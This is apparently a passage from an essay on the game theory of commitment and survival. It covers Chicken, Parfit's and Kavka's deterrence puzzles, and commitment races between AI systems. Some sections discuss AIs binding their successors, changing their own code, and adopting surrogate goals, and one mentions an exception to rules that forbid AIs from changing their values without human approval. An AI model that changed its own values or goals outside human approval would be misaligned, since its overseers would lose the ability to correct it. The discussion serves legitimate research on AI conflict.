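Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* pointed out that some risk of nuclear war would remain whatever the West did. This writer thought that "better red than dead" in practice meant accepting almost certain Communist domination in return for a probable respite of a few decades. A survival-first agent would accept that bargain if it lowered the total risk of destruction, including the risk after the respite. It would keep its weapons if it shared Hook's estimates of the danger. If it shared Russell's,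 it would seek a negotiated settlement, and would submit if it could not get one and thought submission safer than the stand-off.

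## Whether a survival-first agent can bind itself first

A survival-first agent could try to beat a rival by throwing away its steering wheel before its rival does. But it has to decide to do this while it can still steer, when it can usually survive by giving way.

### Throwing away the wheel

Suppose an agent throws its steering wheel out of the window to make its rival swerve, and there is a probability r that the rival has already bound itself or isn't looking. The agent then gets +1 with probability 1 − r and crashes with probability r. If the alternative is to yield for −1, an ordinary player takes the chance whenever r is below its critical risk, but a survival-first agent takes it only if r is exactly zero. Because a survival-first agent can hardly ever be certain that the rival is watching and still free to swerve, it almost never binds itself in order to win.

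A survival-first agent will bind itself, though, if doing so makes it more likely to survive. Suppose each contest carries a 3% risk of a fatal accident before the agent can give way, and that throwing away its steering wheel would scare off 99% of rivals but cause a fatal crash with the rest. The agent would throw the wheel away because that would lower its risk of death from 3% to 1%. It would also stop losing disputes, but that would play no part in its decision.

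### The robber and the drug

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case in which losing control is the safest option. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him call the police, who are fifteen minutes away. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children unless he hands over the gold in the safe within five minutes. Handing over the gold is dangerous because the robber might kill the whole family to stop them from describing his getaway car. Refusing is also dangerous because the robber might kill one child to show he is serious.

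The man remembers Schelling's book on strategy and drinks a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children, and so asks him to kill them. Threats and torture no longer work on the man, and he seems unlikely to note down a number plate. The robber has nothing to gain by staying and less reason to kill anyone. The man might hurt himself or his children in this state, but he has no gun, so the risk is small.

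A survival-first agent would also drink the drug if that were safer than handing over the gold. It would do so if, for example, the robber would kill it with a probability of 30% after getting the gold and 40% after a refusal, and the drug cut the risk to 5%. If the robber wore a mask and had hidden his car, so that handing over the gold carried no risk, the agent would open the safe, whereas an ordinary player might still take the drug to keep the gold.

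The drug works because the robber can see its effect. In the later version in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001), the robber watches the man drink and already knows what the drug does, so the man doesn't have to behave strangely. The drug also wears off, whereas a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel cannot get it back when circumstances change.

### Ignoring threats

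Parfit's other example involves a lasting change of character. Two people share a desert island. Neither can deceive the other, and neither ever does what he believes will be worse for himself. One of them turns himself into a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, even when this harms him. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he makes the other work for him by threatening to use it. Killing him would not help, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number.

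The slave can escape by becoming a "threat-ignorer", who ignores threats whatever the consequences. Once the master can see this change, he has every reason to stop making threats, because another one would only force him to blow them both up. Parfit argues that the slave should make the change, because he will almost certainly gain his freedom and runs only a small risk that the master will threaten him anyway.

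A survival-first agent would not accept even that small risk for freedom. It would remain a slave unless slavery was more dangerous, for instance because the bomb might go off by accident each time the master made a threat. Its master could also treat it worse. Parfit's slave would stop obeying if his life was no longer worth living, but a survival-first agent would keep obeying as long as obedience kept it alive.

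Parfit remarks that the master was foolish not to announce beforehand that he would ignore any change in the slave's character. After such an announcement, becoming a threat-ignorer would probably be fatal for the slave. A rival that expects a survival-first agent to bind itself can likewise announce beforehand that it will ignore the commitment, and the agent will then leave itself free to yield.

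In Parfit's story, the slave's change works at first. Then the master briefly forgets about it and demands a coconut, making his usual threat. The slave refuses, as he is now disposed to do, and the master blows them both up. Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut, since refusing was disastrous for him and better for nobody.

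### Whether a decision is enough

A drug or a missing steering wheel removes the agent's later choice. It would be simpler to decide in advance to refuse and then stick to the decision. Philosophers writing about nuclear deterrence have debated whether a rational agent can do this.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might endanger the human race. Kavka argues that the nation would be right to form the intention, since this would very likely prevent the attack, but wrong to carry it out.

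Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good agent can pledge to retaliate but cannot intend to, because it knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate when the time came. He calls such an agent "a captive in the prison of his own virtue".

The reasons in Kavka's argument are moral, while a survival-first agent swerves to stay alive, but the argument depends little on the kind of reason. *Devil's Bargains* points out that the moral paradox and the paradox about rationality become the same if an agent's aims are good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them irrationally. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, mentions caring above all about survival as one possible reason that rational agents could not be of a mind to retaliate.

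The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view for many years. According to Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Kavka judged making a threat and carrying it out separately, but Gauthier held that if it is rational to make a threat, carrying it out needs no further justification.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) retells Kavka's "toxin puzzle", which isolates the disagreement. A wealthy scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By morning you will either have the money or not, so drinking the toxin gains you nothing. Kavka concludes that drinking it would be irrational, which makes it hard for a rational person to form the intention. Gauthier would drink it, because only someone prepared to drink it can earn the million.

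The two sides can agree about mechanical devices. You could have yourself strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. If this convinced the scholar, it would be worth the unpleasant night. A survival-first agent can also use such a device if doing so lowers its risk of death.

By 1994, Gauthier had given up part of his defence of threats. He compares two farmers. One promises to help with his neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own, and the other threatens to stop maintaining a lane he shares with his neighbour. The farmer who promises has to keep his word only after his neighbour has helped him, and he is still better off than if he had never promised. The farmer who threatens has to act only if the threat fails, which leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. A vow never to yield resembles the threat, because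 the agent has to act on it only when it has failed to keep a rival away.

Gauthier still allows some threats as part of a general policy. A firm that always retaliates against competitors' price cuts may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than without the policy. He rules out an "apocalyptic threat", which would bring utter disaster on the threatener if it failed. The disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained, so a rational agent could not carry out the threat and therefore could not sincerely make it.

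For a survival-first agent, a vow to crash rather than yield is an apocalyptic threat, unless the vow has kept the agent alive. Parfit considers a case in which the slave on the island would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. On a principle that Parfit attributes to Gauthier, the slave should keep ignoring threats, refuse to hand over the coconut and die, because becoming a threat-ignorer has made his life go better overall. Parfit then adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, and the slave will soon be free if he hands the coconut over. Refusing would now be senseless, even though the policy kept him alive in the past.

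A survival-first agent would agree with Parfit. It cares only about its chances of survival from now on, so it would hand over the coconut with or without a rescue party. A rival that knows this will not believe a mere decision to refuse. The agent can bind itself only with something that works even when it wants to change its mind, such as a machine, a drug or a lasting change in its own preferences.

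### A policy of never yielding

Suppose the agent has such a device and can use it to commit itself permanently to refusing every demand from every rival. Whether it should use it depends on how dangerous it is to be known for yielding.

If rivals know that the agent always yields, all of them threaten it, and each threat carries a small risk *a* of an accident that destroys both sides before the agent can give way. If rivals know that the agent always refuses, most leave it alone, but a share *x* threaten it anyway and carry out the threat when it refuses. The risk of death per rival is therefore *a* for an agent that yields and *x* for one that refuses, so refusing is safer only if *x* is below *a*.

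If the accident risk is 0.1%, fewer than one rival in a thousand may carry out a threat against an agent known to refuse. The table compares the two policies for an agent that meets 100 rivals.

| Share of rivals who threaten regardless and carry it out | Chance of death if the agent always refuses | Chance of death if it always yields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
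| 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

The calculation assumes that every rival knows the policy and believes it, that rivals who stay away create no danger, and that the concessions themselves are harmless. It also treats the rivals as independent of one another. Changing these assumptions moves the threshold:

- **Bluffers.** If half of all rivals would still try a bluff against an agent known to refuse, and each bluff carried the same accident risk of 0.1%, the bluffs alone would create half the danger of yielding. The share of rivals who carry out their threats would then have to be below 0.05%.
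- **Rivals who haven't heard.** If 1% of rivals did not know about the policy, and one in ten of those bound itself to a threat before finding out, they would use up the whole allowance of 0.1%.
- **Harmful concessions.** If each concession lowered the agent's chance of survival by another 0.4 percentage points, yielding would carry a risk of about 0.5% per rival, and refusing would be safer as long as x was below that.

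An ordinary player can justify a policy of refusal much more easily, because it also counts the concessions it avoids. If an unthreatened player gets 0, refusing is worthwhile when x is below a + (1 − a)/D. With an accident risk a of 0.1%, this limit is about 10% for D = 10 and 0.2% for D = 1000. As D grows, the limit falls towards a, which is the limit for a survival-first agent.

An agent would find it hard to know whether x is as low as one in a thousand. Even if it were, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing about 3,000 rivals in a row leave known refusers alone or back down. Few agents will have a record that long, so most would have to guess. If one rival in ten would never concede, as in Dixit and colleagues' model of the Cuban missile crisis, and had bound itself to attack anyone who refused, a policy of refusal would be safer only if yielding carried a risk above 10% each time.

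The device must also hold when one of these rivals arrives. At that moment the agent would survive by yielding and will almost certainly die if it refuses, so it would switch the device off if it could. (A refusal aimed at a single persistent rival, which the agent can reconsider at each demand, does not need such a device.)

### Delegating to a bolder agent

The agent could also hand the decision to someone less cautious. An ordinary player who loses 10 in a crash would stand firm against risks of up to 18%, which would discourage many bluffers and rivals who rely on small risks. The delegate would still swerve if a rival had visibly thrown away its steering wheel, so meeting such a rival would be much less dangerous than under a policy of never yielding.

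The agent still has to compare risks of death. Suppose yielding in person carries a 0.1% risk of death per rival. If 5% of rivals would press the delegate anyway, and each of them created a 10% risk of death, delegation would raise the average risk per rival to 0.5%. A survival-first principal would not authorise it, even though the other 95% would make no demands of the delegate. It would authorise delegation if fewer than 1% of rivals pressed the delegate and the others stayed away.

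A very cautious delegate would run less risk in each contest but deter fewer rivals. The principal would choose whoever gave it the best chance of survival, which could well mean acting for itself. It would consider how many disputes each delegate would win only when choosing between equally safe ones.

Delegation also fails if the principal can take back its authority. A rival could ignore the delegate and threaten the principal, who would then recall the delegate or order it to yield. Like any other commitment, the transfer has to be irrevocable, and the rival has to know about it in advance.

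Advanced AI systems might be able to delegate in this way. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, suggests in a 2026 research agenda that such systems could deploy subagents bound to instructions others can inspect. An AI could also lock a successor into a particular demand. If another AI did the same before either could check what the other had done, their successors might be unable to avoid a conflict.

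### Making the threat less deadly

The same agenda is mainly about a different use of commitments, "safe Pareto improvements", which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. They bargain as they would have anyway but make a breakdown less destructive, without having to agree on a fair division.

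One method is simulated conflict, in which the parties bargain as usual but, if they fail to agree, accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. This would rarely help a survival-first agent directly, because the agent gives in before bargaining breaks down. It would help, though, if a misunderstanding would otherwise start a war.

Another method is to give the agent or its successor a surrogate goal, a new goal that rivals will threaten instead of the original one. For example, a survival-first agent could make itself care about an empty barn. It would then concede to a threat to burn the barn, just as it would concede to a threat to crash. If a rival carried out the threat anyway, the agent would lose the barn instead of its life.

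The rival must have a reason to threaten the barn. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that the agent should be as likely to concede to the surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that would hurt the rival slightly more to carry out. A rival that would lose 10 in a crash could then get the same concession with a threat that would lose it only 9.9 if carried out, perhaps by promising to burn some of its own property along with the barn.

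The agent makes the same concessions under this rule. Suppose it meets 100 rivals, each of which would otherwise create a 0.1% risk of a fatal accident. If 90 of them threatened the barn instead, at no risk of death, the agent's total risk would fall from 9.5% to about 1%, but it would still give in to all 100.

A survival-first agent might even have to make more concessions, because some rivals may be too timid to risk a crash but willing to risk burning a barn. The research agenda describes a related danger, that parties will demand more once they expect conflict to be less harmful. One possible safeguard is for each party to make the same demands it would if the other had not joined the arrangement. The agent would value this safeguard, but it would accept the arrangement without it if doing so lowered its total risk of death.

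A survival-first agent would have trouble keeping its side of the arrangement, which is to concede when a rival threatens the barn. Refusing might be safe, and the agent would then keep what the rival demanded and let the barn burn. A rival that expected this would go back to threatening a crash. The agent therefore has to commit in advance to conceding. It has good reason to do so, because this commitment makes its death less likely, whereas a commitment to stand firm usually makes its death more likely.

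The commitment needs careful limits. If the agent really came to care about the barn as much as its life, it might run into a fire to save it. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent doesn't have to change its preferences so broadly and only needs to respond to surrogate threats in the right way. This narrower change is also safer for a survival-first agent.

According to the research agenda, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Developers could also rule them out by accident, for example by strictly forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting humans is impossible.

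## Commitment races between two survival-first agents

A survival-first agent almost never binds itself to win a dispute, because it can't be sure that its rival is still free to swerve. Two such agents therefore pose little danger to each other when they compete for something other than survival. But if binding itself first would make an agent safer, both have reason to hurry, and they can both end up bound and collide, as ordinary players can.

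### Why ordinary players hurry

In a commitment race, each side tries to bind itself before it learns that the other has done so. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that such races threaten any agents that judge their options purely by expected consequences. These agents ignore history, including whether they face a bad choice only because somebody threatened them.

Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten a victim whenever they expect it to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they expect that doing so will invite many more. An agent that commits first can therefore dictate terms to one that commits later.

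Which agent counts as "first" depends on what each side knows, not on when it commits. An agent gives way to commitments it knows about, so it gains by committing before it learns of any. It would also gain by taking time to understand the situation, but the other side could commit in the meantime. If both commit in ignorance, they may make a disaster unavoidable.

Suppose two ordinary drivers, who would each lose 10 in a crash, have a minute in which to throw out their steering wheels, and each needs one second to notice that the other has done it. If both pick a moment at random, there is about a 3% chance that they act within a second of each other and crash, and their average payoff is −0.33. A driver who instead acts at the very start crashes only if the other acts within the next second, and averages about +0.82. But both drivers have this same reason to act early. If both pick a random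 moment in the first ten seconds, the chance of a crash rises to 19%, and if both act immediately, they are certain to crash.

Even commitments meant to be fair can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences, AI systems with abilities as broad as a human's, that each commit early to punishing bullying. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for.

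Suppose Alice and Bob have to share 100 units, and Bob has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice about 67 and Bob about 33. If Alice has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob to the Nash solution, each may ask for what seems a fair share and be punished by the other for it.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may not see such a disaster coming, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough. He answers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people by arguing that an AI could bind itself just by changing its own code, and that people do fight where no authority keeps order. He describes his claims as weakly held and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

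The argument also depends on what the agents expect each other to do. Committing early helps an agent only if its opponent gives way. If many opponents would rather fight than submit, early commitment mostly leads to fights, and an agent that knows this has reason not to commit early.

### When only a prize is at stake

Two survival-first agents are cowards in Kokotajlo's sense but rarely bullies. Neither commits to going straight while there is any chance that the other has done so, and both swerve if there is any chance of an accident, so neither wins the prize.

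When both sides swerve in Chicken, their combined payoff is no lower than if only one had swerved, because two payoffs of 0 add up to the same as +1 and −1. But some prizes are lost if nobody claims them. Two survival-first salvage crews might both stay away from a sinking ship full of gold, each afraid of colliding with the other.

Ordinary players can solve this problem by tossing a coin that both can see. On heads, Alice goes straight and Bob swerves, and on tails they do the opposite. Neither gains by ignoring the coin if the other obeys it. If a crash has a utility of −10, Alice still does better by going straight on heads as long as the chance that Bob has misread the coin is below 10%.

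A survival-first Alice would go straight only if she were certain that Bob had seen heads and would swerve. Asking him to confirm would help, but he could still misunderstand her question or change his mind. The agents need a procedure in which taking the prize is no more dangerous than leaving it. For example, they could ask a third party to toss the coin and deliver the prize to the winner.

### When survival itself is contested

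Suppose two ships reach a narrow harbour entrance in a storm. Both captains put survival first, and each can lash his wheel to hold a course for the entrance. If neither does, both hesitate outside, and each has a 2% chance of sinking. If only one lashes his wheel, he gets in safely, while the other waits longer and has a 5% chance of sinking. If both lash their wheels, they may collide, and each sinks with probability c.

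| | Other captain stays free | Other captain lashes his wheel |
|---|---|---|
| **Captain stays free** | 2%, 2% | 5%, 0% |
| **Captain lashes his wheel** | 0%, 5% | c, c |

The table gives each captain's chance of sinking. If c is 4%, lashing the wheel is safer whatever the other captain does. It lowers a captain's risk from 2% to 0% if the other stays free, and from 5% to 4% if the other also lashes. Both captains therefore lash their wheels and face a 4% risk, although each would have faced only 2% if both had stayed free. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever c is between 2% and 5%.

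If c is 50%, the game is Chicken again. Each captain wants to lash his wheel if the other stays free and to stay free if the other has lashed his. There are two equilibria in which one captain gets in safely and the other waits. There is also a mixed one, in which each captain lashes his wheel with some probability p that makes the two options equally safe for the other:

0.5p = 0.02(1 − p) + 0.05p, which gives p = 2/47, or about 4.3%.

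The next table shows the mixed equilibrium for different collision risks.

| Risk if both lash their wheels (c) | Chance that each does | Chance that both do | Each captain's total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 0.18% | 2.13% |
| 100% | 2.1% | 0.04% | 2.06% |

A survival-first agent never randomises over whether to risk its life for a prize, but it can randomise here because both options are dangerous. The mixed equilibrium holds only if nothing but survival is at stake. If the captain who got in first also won a reward, the reward would break the tie between the two options and both captains would stop randomising.

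The captains also have reason to race. If c is 50% and one captain expects the other to lash his wheel soon, waiting carries a 5% risk. Acting immediately is safer as long as the chance that both act at once is below 10%. An ordinary player who loses 19 in a crash would accept the same 10% chance in Chicken, since his critical risk is 2/20. So the captains behave much like ordinary players, except that they compete for safety instead of a prize. Putting survival first doesn't protect them, because each can improve his own chance of survival by reducing the other's.

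### Fear of a surprise attack

Fear of striking second can drive two sides to attack even if neither wants anything from the other. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small initial chance of attack between two rational players who understood their predicament could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each feared what the other feared.

Suppose a survival-first government has a 1% chance of destruction if neither side attacks and a 10% chance if it attacks alone. If both attack at once, the chance is 40%, and if it waits and is caught by surprise, the chance is 60%. With these numbers, attacking is safer only if the other side is more than about 31% likely to attack. Two such governments can therefore end up at peace or at war, depending on whether they trust each other not to attack.

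A small number of aggressive governments can destroy this trust. Suppose 10% of governments would attack regardless of the danger. Another 15%, which are more vulnerable to surprise, attack if they think the chance of being attacked is above 8%. A further 15% attack if they think it is above 20%, and the rest attack if they think it is above 31%. Since 10% is above the lowest threshold, the share of attackers rises to 25%, then to 40%, and finally to 100%. If only 5% had been aggressive at the start, none of the others would have attacked.

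In the harbour with c at 50%, a captain who thinks the other has probably lashed his wheel keeps his own free, because being caught waiting is much safer there than a collision. In the surprise attack, being caught waiting is the worst outcome, so fear of the other side's move has the opposite effect.

Schelling's work on surprise attack led him to argue for protecting the weapons each side would use to retaliate, for example by putting them in underground silos or submarines. This makes waiting less dangerous. If protection lowered the risk to a government caught by surprise from 60% to 42%, attacking would be safer than waiting only if the other side was more than 82% likely to attack.

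Better warning also helps, but as Schelling explains in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a warning system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. On a fixed budget, making one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common. In a dispute over a prize, a survival-first agent can set its alarm to be very sensitive, because a false alarm only makes it yield. But if it responds to alarms by attacking, a false alarm can start a war.

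### Economic models of rival commitments

Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) is the best-known early model of when two bargainers who can both bind themselves will clash. Two players each demand a share of a pie without knowing how large the penalty for backing down will be. If the demands add up to more than the pie, each player learns its own penalty and decides whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other has offered. If both stick, both get nothing. Crawford showed that rational players may fail to agree, and that they always run some risk of this if high penalties are unlikely.

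Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, studies a version in which both sides learn how much each would lose by backing down before deciding whether to do so. His example is the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare, who demanded changes to an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew at first whom the public would support. Once huge crowds had gathered behind Hazare, he would have lost his credibility by backing down, and the government gave in.

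Suppose backing down is either free or impossibly costly, and each player independently has a 30% chance of the high cost. If both ask for half the pie, they agree. But one of them can do better by asking for nearly everything and accepting half if it can back down. It then gets half the pie 70% of the time. In another 21% of cases, it cannot back down but the other player can, so it gets nearly everything. On average it gets about 56%. If both players ask for nearly everything, 9% of the time neither can back down and both get nothing. Dutta finds that whenever the chance of a high cost is below one half, every equilibrium includes some risk of disagreement.

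If disagreement were fatal, survival-first players would keep their demands low enough to avoid it. They might still do well in Dutta's model, because it splits any unclaimed amount equally between the players, so each gets half if both ask for nothing.

Disagreement can also disappear among ordinary players if the loss from backing down can take any value and both players learn it almost exactly. A player who demands more leaves less for the other, who then has less reason to back down. If both face the same loss and it is low enough for one of them to back down, the player with the much larger demand does so, and each therefore prefers to make the smaller demand. Dutta's later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, also ties the strength of commitments to the players' demands. In its model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately,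 but the model also has equilibria with delay.

A 2008 model by the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen gives a bleaker result. A player can pay a small amount to try to bind itself, and the attempt succeeds with probability q, whatever the player demands. If q is below 1, both players try to claim the whole pie, and they clash with probability q². If q is 90%, they clash 81% of the time. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that such clashes may be unavoidable if the players can bind themselves only before negotiations begin.

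The players in that model risk little, because they get nothing from a clash, the same as from giving up the whole pie. In Chicken, a crash is worse than yielding. If two ordinary drivers can each try to bind themselves, and each attempt succeeds with probability q, trying is better whatever the other driver does only if q is below 1/D, where D is the cost of a crash. If D is 10 and q is 5%, both try, and they crash 0.25% of the time. Survival-first drivers competing for a prize would not try. In the harbour with c at 50%, both captains would try if q were below 2/47, because collisions would then be rare enough to make trying safer than waiting.

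Commitments that can wear off are less dangerous. In a later model, *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random times, and the players agree once one of them is free to back down. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the agreement. In a strike, both sides can wait for a commitment to wear off, but in Chicken this has to happen before the cars meet.

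More than two parties can make matters worse. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that if everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which the players waste some of what they could have shared, but if a majority is enough, they never waste any. Chicken is closer to the case where everyone has to agree, because any two drivers on a collision course can crash whatever the others want.

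A player who will see its rival's commitment before acting should often avoid committing itself. In an experiment from *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), a proposer offers a responder a share of 12 euros. If they fail to agree, the proposer gets 2 euros and the responder gets nothing. In one version, both can first commit to a minimum share. The proposer sees the responder's minimum before making an offer, so committing can't help her and may prevent an agreement. The responder should therefore commit to a minimum of 10 euros, and the proposer should make no commitment and offer that amount.

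Most people did neither. Responders bound themselves to roughly equal shares, and so did proposers, although they could gain nothing by it. In the later rounds, almost every pair agreed. A shared idea of fairness prevented clashes between people who had bound themselves without knowing what the other would do. But they were dividing only a few euros, so a clash did them far less harm than a crash would have.

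### Delaying commitments

One proposed remedy for commitment races is to give everyone time to withdraw. The parties register their commitments with a trusted system, such as an international body or a computer network, which records their order of arrival. No commitment takes effect until a fixed period has passed. Until then, a party can still back out, as if a driver who had thrown the steering wheel out of the car could get it back.

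Suppose Alice registers a commitment to go straight, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has heard about hers. During the waiting period, each submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. Because Bob registered second, the rules let him make his decision depend on Alice's, but she can't make hers depend on his. He chooses to withdraw if she keeps her commitment. She keeps it, so his is withdrawn and he swerves.

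The decisions have to stay sealed until the waiting period ends. Otherwise, the drivers would race to show each other that they had already decided. To discourage leaks, anyone who learns a decision early gets the power to cancel the commitment. Even so, a driver could announce his decision and hire a trustworthy agent to submit it. Drivers could also bind themselves outside the system. And someone who came second could refuse to withdraw in order to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

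Two survival-first drivers would avoid a crash under this system but still might not claim the prize. Bob would withdraw if Alice didn't, but Alice would also withdraw unless she was certain that he would. The system is more useful to the captains in the harbour with c at 50%. Suppose the captain who registered first thinks there is a more than 90% chance that the other will withdraw. Keeping his commitment then carries a risk of less than 5%, so he keeps it. The captains could still race to register first, but a tie would no longer make a collision likely.

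### Conditional commitments

A driver could skip a waiting period by making a conditional commitment, such as a promise to go straight unless the other has already bound himself. This is safe if he can reliably tell who committed first. But an opponent who knows about the promise can bind himself without conditions and win. If both drivers promise to go straight whenever the other swerves, the promises don't determine which one wins. In more complicated disputes, both sides may be unable to list every commitment that could clash with their own.

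Another suggestion is to reject unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable, as one of the learning programs in Hutter's bargaining game could. In Chicken, a driver could go straight slightly more than one time in 11 against an opponent who has bound himself to go straight. If the opponent gets 1 for winning and −10 for a crash, he would then do better to stay uncommitted and settle for 0.

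This works only if opponents expect it before they bind themselves. It doesn't stop an opponent who is already bound or who has a different idea of what is fair. A survival-first driver still can't use it to win a prize.

### Updatelessness

Some decision theorists have suggested that capable agents could avoid these problems by being "updateless". An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best given its initial beliefs and sticks to it whatever it learns later. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts you would have paid on heads. Paying gains you nothing once you have seen heads, but a policy of paying is worth $450 on average before the toss, so an updateless agent pays.

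Such an agent can stick to a refusal without a machine to enforce it. A survival-first version could even refuse a demand when refusing was likely to kill it, if its initial beliefs implied that a policy of refusing would make it safer overall. An ordinary survival-first agent would give in to the same demand.

Critics object that this moves the race to an earlier stage. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and the agent may make them before it knows much about its opponents. Suppose two updateless drivers, each with a payoff of −10 from a crash, start out believing the other is 95% likely to swerve. Each expects an average payoff of +0.45 from going straight and −0.05 from swerving, so both choose a policy of going straight and crash.

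Defenders reply that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, because its policy can specify how to respond to whatever it learns, and that very capable agents should be able to find policies that work well together. The critics answer that an agent still has to decide in advance which information should affect its behaviour, and that agents with different initial beliefs may decide differently. An opponent may exploit the agent if its behaviour depends on what the opponent does, but the two may crash if it doesn't. Greater intelligence might not solve the problem, because it also helps opponents find new ways to gain an advantage.

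Putting survival first doesn't remove this danger. In the harbour with c at 50%, an updateless captain would lash his wheel if he initially thought the chance of the other captain doing so was below 2/47. If both captains initially put that chance at 1%, both would lash their wheels, and each would have a 50% chance of sinking.

### Committing before looking

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that agents need not rush to commit. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) An agent has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, but it can think for as long as it likes before looking. Capable agents would use that time to choose moderate demands that were likely to be compatible.

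The post also suggests how to keep small mistakes from becoming disasters. Suppose each side commits to claiming 51% of a pie. These claims clash, so each side destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers a smaller one, and both sides end up with 47%.

If both sides claim x% and follow the same rule, each ends up with 200 − 3x percent of the pie. Claims of 60% leave each side with 20%, and claims of two-thirds leave both with nothing. The extra punishment matters because a side that lost only its excess could claim 70% at no risk, hoping the other would ask for just 30%.

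A survival-first agent could follow this rule if the two agents were dividing money it didn't need to survive. But a car crash usually can't be scaled down to match how far the agents' claims overlap. The agents could first agree to make a clash less deadly, as in the proposals for AI systems to use simulated wars or surrogate goals.

Within days, the post's author had lost confidence in its main argument, because an agent might be unable to avoid imagining what the other side would do before it committed. The author then found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that plans to punish excessive demands could exempt opponents that had bound themselves without knowing about the exemption. This would avoid some pointless fights without encouraging anyone who knew about the exemption to exploit it. But if agents generally made this exemption, an opponent that bound itself blindly would win, and the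 commitment race would return. The author still thought the punishment rule might prevent small overlaps from turning into disasters.

A survival-first agent would want the exception whenever yielding to a bound opponent was safer than fighting it. Another survival-first agent would not exploit the exception just to win a prize, but it might do so to survive, as in the harbour when c is 50%. There, a captain who thought the other captain was 98% likely to stay free could cut his risk of sinking from about 2% to 1% by lashing his wheel without looking.

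## Whether concealing the priority restores bargaining power

A rival can exploit a survival-first agent only if it at least suspects that the agent puts survival first. The agent could try to look the same as opponents who would never give way. This helps in a single contest where both sides choose at the same moment, but much less when the rival can first create a small danger and watch what the agent does.

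### One play against an unknown opponent

Suppose a rival with a crash cost D of 10 can't tell which type of opponent it faces. Some opponents are survival-first agents, which swerve, and the rest are tough, meaning they always go straight. An ordinary player goes straight only if the chance of its opponent doing the same is below 1/D, so this rival swerves if more than 10% of opponents are tough. A survival-first agent then gets 0, instead of the −1 it would get if the rival recognised it.

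An agent that puts survival first never gets the +1 for winning, even when concealing that priority makes the rival swerve, because it swerves too in case the rival goes straight by mistake. If such mistakes were rare enough, an ordinary player that the rival couldn't tell apart from this agent would go straight and nearly always win.

Concealing that it puts survival first helps the agent only if the rival might be facing a tough opponent who ignores commitments. The rival then gains nothing by throwing out its steering wheel, because tough opponents would crash into it anyway. It would still need 90% of opponents to swerve for driving straight to be worthwhile, the same share as without the commitment. If the agent hides among ordinary players instead, the rival can visibly commit to driving straight, and everyone swerves, including the agent.

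Hiding its priority also makes the agent safer in this game. Suppose each driver does the opposite of what it intends 1% of the time. The agent then crashes in about 1% of plays against a rival that intends to go straight, but in only 0.01% against one that intends to swerve. A survival-first agent would hide its priority for that reason alone, though doing so also improves its payoff.

### When pretending is safe

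An agent that can back out unharmed can go further and act tough. In one of Slantchev's lectures, a challenger decides whether to escalate a dispute with a defender who doesn't know if the challenger is tough or weak. If the defender resists, a tough challenger attacks and a weak one backs down. The defender gets −10 for conceding, 10 if a weak challenger backs down and −15 if a tough one attacks. Resisting is worthwhile only if the defender thinks the challenger is less than 80% likely to be tough.

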